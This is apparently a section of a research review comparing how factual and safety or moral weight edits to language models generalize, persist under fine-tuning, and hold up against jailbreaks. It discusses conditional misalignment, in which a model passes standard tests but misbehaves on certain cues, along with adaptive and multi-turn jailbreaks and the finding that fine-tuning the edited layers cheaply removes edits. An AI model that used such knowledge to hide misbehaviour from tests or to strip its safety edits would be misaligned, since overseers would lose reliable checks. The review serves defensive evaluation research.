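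BehaviorBench has no matched control like the true-fact datasets, which show that fine-tuning on the topic alone doesn't cause the effect. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned on many examples about each fact rather than using ROME or a similar editor, so we don't know whether a rank-one edit has the same effect.

ROME changes what one layer returns for a subject and may leave evidence of the old answer elsewhere in the network. After a harmful moral edit, a probe could measure whether the model still represents the action as wrong. If the conflict between the edit and the old judgment causes the broad shift in other moral judgments, edits that leave more of the old judgment in place should cause larger shifts. A false but morally neutral edit should also lower moral accuracy, while a benevolent edit that agrees with what the model already represents should not.

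In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Models had seemed to recover quickly after a little corrective training, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers controlled for response length. The wording of questions and answers in BehaviorBench could similarly influence results.

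Tests can also miss a real change in behavior. *Conditional misalignment* found that common countermeasures, such as further training on harmless data, can make a model look normal on standard tests while it still misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues. BehaviorBench's tests resemble its edits, so they should be good at catching a shift that depends on such cues, but they are weaker evidence of whether the model would behave differently in an ordinary conversation. Stable scores on trivia and mathematics can't establish that a moral edit is narrow, because those tests may lack the cues that trigger a wider change.

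### Written dilemmas and actual conduct

Huang and colleagues call the edited models agents, but they tested them with written questions and acknowledge that they studied only text. The models had no tools or tasks, and their choices had no consequences. When a model answers a question such as "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?", it is only stating an intention. Kocielnik and colleagues found that such statements predicted behavior reasonably well within the same conversation, but for most models they did not when the task was given in a new conversation.

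BehaviorBench uses Jiminy Cricket's scenarios only as descriptions for the model to judge, but they come from games in which a player has to act, which allows a better test. A researcher could edit one judgment, let the model play the original games, and count its harmful moves before and after the edit. If the model changed its judgment of stealing but stole no more often in the games, the edit would have changed its answer but not how it acts.

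## Do behavior edits generalize better or worse than factual edits?

Edits to facts and edits to behavior can both reach too few inputs or too many. Critics of factual editing usually complain that an edit changes too little. Factual edits often carry over to a reworded question but seldom to the consequences of the new fact, and they also damage other facts about the same subject. A single moral edit may change a model's answers to many other dilemmas. Safety edits can spread to harmless requests, yet they often miss a new jailbreak or a request in another language. We can't compare the published success rates directly because the scoring rules differ so much.

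### Which answers should change after an edit to a fact?

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that a good edit should also update whatever follows from the new fact, and they call these further changes ripple effects. The table shows how a perfect edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris would affect the answers to six other questions.

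| Question | Before | After | What the question tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where would you go to visit the Space Needle? | Seattle | Paris | Rewording |
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | United States | France | A logical consequence |
| Who is the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands? | Seattle's mayor | Paris's mayor | Combining the edit with a fact about Paris |
| Where is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Seattle | Paris | Reaching the edit from a different starting point |
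| How tall is the Space Needle? | 605 feet | 605 feet | Another fact about the same subject |
| Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle | Seattle | A neighboring subject |

Even for factual edits, it isn't always clear which other facts should change. If an edit moves the Space Needle, which was built for the 1962 World's Fair, to Paris, should the model also say the fair took place there? Cohen and colleagues avoid most such cases by writing logical rules for 54 relations and testing only facts within two steps of the edit.

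Factual edits are tested on rewordings, consequences and neighboring facts, and a safety edit on counterfeiting has rough equivalents. The same request inside another jailbreak is a rewording. Refusing to help someone spend the forged notes is something like a consequence, and explaining how shops detect forgeries is a neighboring behavior that the edit should leave unchanged. But nobody has a set of rules for deriving these cases from the edit, so each benchmark's designers decide what the edit should cover.

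### What ROME and MEMIT first reported

In 2022, factual editing looked close to solved. On CounterFact, ROME scored 96.4% on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J. The edited GPT-J gave the right answer for 78.9% of neighboring subjects, compared with 83.0% before the edit. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighboring subjects.

These scores only compare the probabilities of the new answer and the true one, which is lenient. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 3%, "Seattle" 2% and some other word 40% would pass, although it would probably write neither city.

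Meng and colleagues also examined free text. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that he invented the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics. The edit did more than swap one word, although the vaccine claim is made up and doesn't follow from the new fact. For 50 facts, fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent.

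### Do the consequences follow?

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark with 4,000 factual edits and roughly 19 to 27 test questions for each. They scored only successful edits, and only on questions the model could answer before the edit. The table gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy in percent.

| | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new answer | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
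| Reaching the edit from a different subject | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Other facts about the same subject, which should not change | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The first three rows show edits that affect too little, and the last row shows one that affects too much. The model had answered the last row's questions correctly before the edit, and it got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards. CounterFact's locality test missed this damage because it covers neighboring subjects, not other properties of the edited subject.

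The benchmark's one easy test asks about the subject by another name, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince. Accuracy on this test was at least 86.8% in every setting.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the old answer in 27% of its failures and LLaMA-7B in 20.5%. In the rest, the models said something like "unknown", named another wrong answer or wrote unrelated text. So when a ripple effect fails, the edit has usually disturbed the related knowledge without updating it. The samples probably include some questions whose answers should have stayed the same, which would lower the share of old answers somewhat.

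An edit's logical consequences were harder to update when the subject was well known. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of them right for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. The researchers suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than ROME, by more than 10 points on average in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA-7B.

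Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE*. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" Each question in their main dataset depends on two to four facts, and the researchers edit one to four of them. The table gives percentages for GPT-J.

| | All facts in the chain recalled separately | Question answered directly | Question answered with written reasoning |
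|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (old answers) | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |

The edited models usually knew every fact they needed but couldn't combine them. Before editing, combining the facts had been difficult but often possible.

Having the model write out its reasoning more than doubled ROME's score, which fits how the edit works. If the question never names the subject, the model may only work out whom it is about in later layers, after the edited layer has run. Writing the name down lets the edited layer process it. But even with written reasoning, ROME reached only half the original accuracy. MeLLo, the researchers' own method, did much better by storing the edits in an external memory and checking each step of the answer against it.

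### Free answers and a thousand edits

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many edits fail even on the edited question when the model has to write the answer itself. Editing papers often use teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts the next token. An early mistake therefore can't lead to later ones, and the test stops where the correct answer ends. The researchers instead let the model write until it stopped, then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer was right.

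The two tests were compared on zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit. QAEdit is a new set of 19,249 ordinary trivia questions, and the comparison included only those that the model got wrong before editing. The table shows average success rates in percent across six editors and three models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B).

| | Edited question, teacher forcing | Edited question, free answer | Rewording, teacher forcing | Rewording, free answer |
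|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

On zsRE and QAEdit, freely generated answers to reworded questions were nearly as good as those to the edited question, so most of the loss there occurs before rewording. On CounterFact, rewording halved the success rate. A variant of ROME scored only 45% on CounterFact's paraphrases in Llama-2-7B-chat, even with teacher forcing. The original score was 96%, probably mostly because it used a more lenient test that compared two probabilities, though the models also differ.

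Many edited models gave the right answer but then added text that spoiled it. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. In Llama-3-8B, ROME's success rate was 95.4% when answers were cut off at the length of the correct one, but 47.8% when the model generated until it stopped on its own. DINM causes similar repetition in some models. An evaluator checking factual accuracy can mark this repetition as a failure, while SafeEdit's classifier may count it as a safe response.

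Results were worse after many successive edits. After 1,000 edits to QAEdit questions, made one at a time, the average success rate on free answers was 9.3%. The paper's text gives this as the average without FT-M, but the published scores show that it includes FT-M and that the average without it is about 3%. FT-M kept 40.5% of its edits, but its locality score averaged only 9%, so it had also changed most of the unrelated answers.

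Newer editors do better, at least on the older kind of test. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEdit still had a success rate of 84.3% after 10,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, compared with 48.6% for MEMIT. These success rates don't measure whether the model would state the edited facts correctly in free text.

### Do edits survive later training?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after changing it, and Cheng and colleagues measured how this affects edited facts. They made 1,000 edits to zsRE facts, then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

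| | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Edits usually decayed, but by very different amounts. Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost all intact but removed most of Llama-2-7B's. A score of about 24% may mean hardly any edits survived, since the unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on zsRE in ROME's original tests.

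Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they are restricted to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, and later training can overwrite those directions without affecting anything measured during training. If so, an editor that does less damage may also produce shorter-lived edits. The researchers also found that fine-tuning only the edited layers effectively removed edits, so someone who knows where an edit is can undo it with fairly little compute.

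Facts from a model's original training seem to survive fine-tuning better than edited facts do. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) edited GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuned it on four tasks, and reported that the model kept a smaller share of the edited facts than of the original ones, whose retention stayed at about 80% throughout.

There seems to be no published test that fine-tunes a safety-edited model on unrelated data and then checks whether it still refuses harmful requests. According to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), models with ordinary safety training often refuse far fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on data from a specialized field. The paper's proposed remedy is to edit the fine-tuned model's weights, copying in the original model's refusal direction. Given how factual edits decay,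 it seems wise to assume that a safety edit needs the same repair after fine-tuning until someone shows otherwise.

Successive edits are also a problem, since DINM failed in most models after only ten, far fewer than the thousand used in the factual tests.

### Attacks, languages and conversations

Testing with a fixed set of jailbreaks can overstate a defense's strength, because a real attacker can adapt to the defense. Wang, Qiu and colleagues came closest to testing edited models against such an attacker. They generated new attacks against models edited with EVA, and the success rates stayed low. Those attacks were adapted to the edited weights, but with the usual goal of making a harmful answer more likely. Nobody appears to have published a test in which the attacker designs the attack around the edit, for example to avoid the edit's keys or evade ToxEdit's detector.

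*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks raised the average success rate against earlier defenses to 0.74, although the method it proposes held up. This is a good reason not to rely on low success rates from attacks that ignore the defense, though it isn't direct evidence about weight edits.

Attackers can also spread a request over several turns of a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that many of the best defenses against single prompts remain vulnerable to this. One of them, circuit breakers, achieved state-of-the-art results on single prompts but failed against multi-turn attacks written by people. No one seems to have published a multi-turn test of a model with a safety edit.

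Researchers have paid more attention to other languages. DINM's results showed that protection from an English edit often doesn't carry over to translated requests. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* also made edits directly in other languages, using 100 test items in English and eight other languages, including Bengali, Thai and Chinese. These edits too worked only for certain combinations of model and editing method, so translating the training example isn't a reliable fix. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety methods in general transfer unreliably between languages and often do worse in languages with little training data.

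Researchers have rarely tested factual edits against inputs chosen to defeat them. The nearest equivalent is a harder locality test. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) puts the edited statement before a question about a neighboring subject, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". The added statement makes the model more likely to repeat the new city, but this test is mild compared with a jailbreak.

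### Five tests side by side

The table compares the evidence for behavior edits and factual edits. The behavior column relies mostly on safety edits, because researchers have tested them most thoroughly.

| Test | Edits to facts | Edits to behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | In free answers to QAEdit questions, 39% success on the edited question and 35% on rewordings (Yang, Sun and colleagues) | In LLaMA2, the same question under a new attack gets a safe response 77% of the time after DINM and 47% after FT-L |
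| Implications | 14% to 39% correct in GPT-2 XL (Cohen and colleagues); 7% to 8% of multi-step questions in GPT-J, or 12% to 20% with written reasoning (Zhong and colleagues) | No direct test. Moral edits shift other judgments, but the cause is unclear |
| Unrelated inputs | After one ROME edit, most neighboring subjects keep their answers, but most other facts about the edited subject do not | DINM changes nearly every answer to harmless instructions in LLaMA3; ToxEdit changes few, thanks to its detector |
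| Persistence | Most editors fail after 1,000 edits in a row; fine-tuning removes anywhere from almost none to most edits (Cheng and colleagues) | Ten DINM edits in a row fail in five of six models; four DELMAN edits work in one. No published test after unrelated fine-tuning |
| Inputs chosen to defeat the edit | Hardly tested beyond misleading prompts about neighbors | EVA resists newly generated attacks. No published test of attacks designed around the edit or spread over several turns. English edits often fail in other languages |

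### Do factual edits reach too little and behavior edits too much?

Factual and behavior edits can both generalize too little or too much. Factual edits fail to update most consequences of the new fact, but they also overwrite other facts about the same subject, and plain fine-tuning on one fact changes the model's answers about most neighboring subjects. DINM's edits make LLaMA3 respond to ordinary questions with apologies, while other behavior edits have little effect. AlphaEdit's restricted safety edit raised LLaMA-2's refusal of jailbreaks by less than a point, MEND's personality edits scored no better than chance, and PALETTE had little effect on Mistral.

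A better explanation is that both kinds of edit spread to inputs whose internal states resemble those of the edited input, whether or not the inputs are logically related. An edit to the Space Needle's city wrongly affects the question about its height, because the internal states are nearly the same, and misses the question about the 1962 World's Fair, which doesn't contain the tower's name. A refusal edit can spread to harmless requests for the same reason, and it may miss a translated jailbreak that produces a different internal state. On this account, factual and behavior edits differ mainly in which inputs have similar internal states.

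This explanation fits the results on ROME and DINM well, but researchers have tested it directly only in a few cases, such as the overlap between keys for reworded questions in GPT-J. A much stronger test would be to measure the key overlap for each RippleEdits question and each harmless instruction, then check whether it predicts which answers change.

### How much of the difference comes from scoring?

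A question about the consequences of a factual edit usually has one correct answer. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model must also say that the tower is in France and that its city's mayor is the mayor of Paris. An edit that makes the model answer "Paris" to every question about the tower fails both tests. A safety edit can pass such tests much more easily, because the same apology is a correct response to every harmful request.

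A safety judge passes any response that isn't harmful. We can estimate how much this leniency matters by marking factual edits in a similar way, so that a question passes whenever the model stops giving the old answer. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 37.9% of the questions that combine the edit with a fact about the new answer. In the sample of failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, 27% gave the old answer. If the same share applies here, the other 73% of failures would now pass, and the score would rise from 38% to about 83% without any change to the model. This assumes that failures on these questions resemble failures on the whole benchmark, but the size of the increase shows that a raw comparison of behavior and factual edits means little.

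The benchmarks also differ in how well the model performs before editing. QAEdit uses only questions that the model gets wrong, so its initial accuracy is zero. On SafeEdit, the unedited LLaMA2-7B-Chat already responds safely to 44% of the main test prompts. To adjust for this, one can divide an editor's improvement by the largest improvement possible. For example, if the rate of safe responses rises from 40% to 70%, the edit has achieved half of the possible 60-point improvement.

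Differences in models and editors are easier to control for, because researchers have tested MEND on both facts and safety in the same two models. The table shows the percentage of the possible improvement that MEND achieved. The factual scores come from free-form answers to QAEdit questions, and the safety scores come from SafeEdit.

| | Fact: edited question | Fact: rewording | Safety: edited prompt | Safety: same question, new attack |
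|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 33 | 33 | 87 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 52 | 81 | 17 |

MEND's safety edits succeeded on their own prompts far more often than its factual edits did, but they kept much less of that success under a new attack than the factual edits kept under a rewording. This is the opposite of what we would expect if behavior edits spread too far. The comparison isn't fair, since a new jailbreak changes far more of the prompt than a paraphrase does. MEND also needs training before it can edit, and the two teams probably trained it on different data. But the comparison shows that the raw Llama-2 scores, 43% for the new attack and 33% for the rewording, would have wrongly made the safety edits look like they generalized better.

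How far an edit spreads may depend more on its target, the new answer it teaches, than on whether the input concerns a fact or a behavior. Li, Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to teach Llama2-7B-Chat the same refusal for 40 factual questions, which ruined nearly all its other answers. In an earlier experiment, MEMIT taught GPT-J a different new answer for each of 10,000 facts and preserved most neighboring answers. Both sets of edits concerned facts, so the shared refusal may explain the difference, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and measures also differed.

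A cleaner experiment would keep the model, the editor and the 40 questions the same and change only the target response. One version would use a different false answer for each question, and the other would use the same refusal for all of them. If only the shared refusal spread to other questions, over-editing would result mostly from the target responses used in safety edits rather than from where the model stores its behavior.
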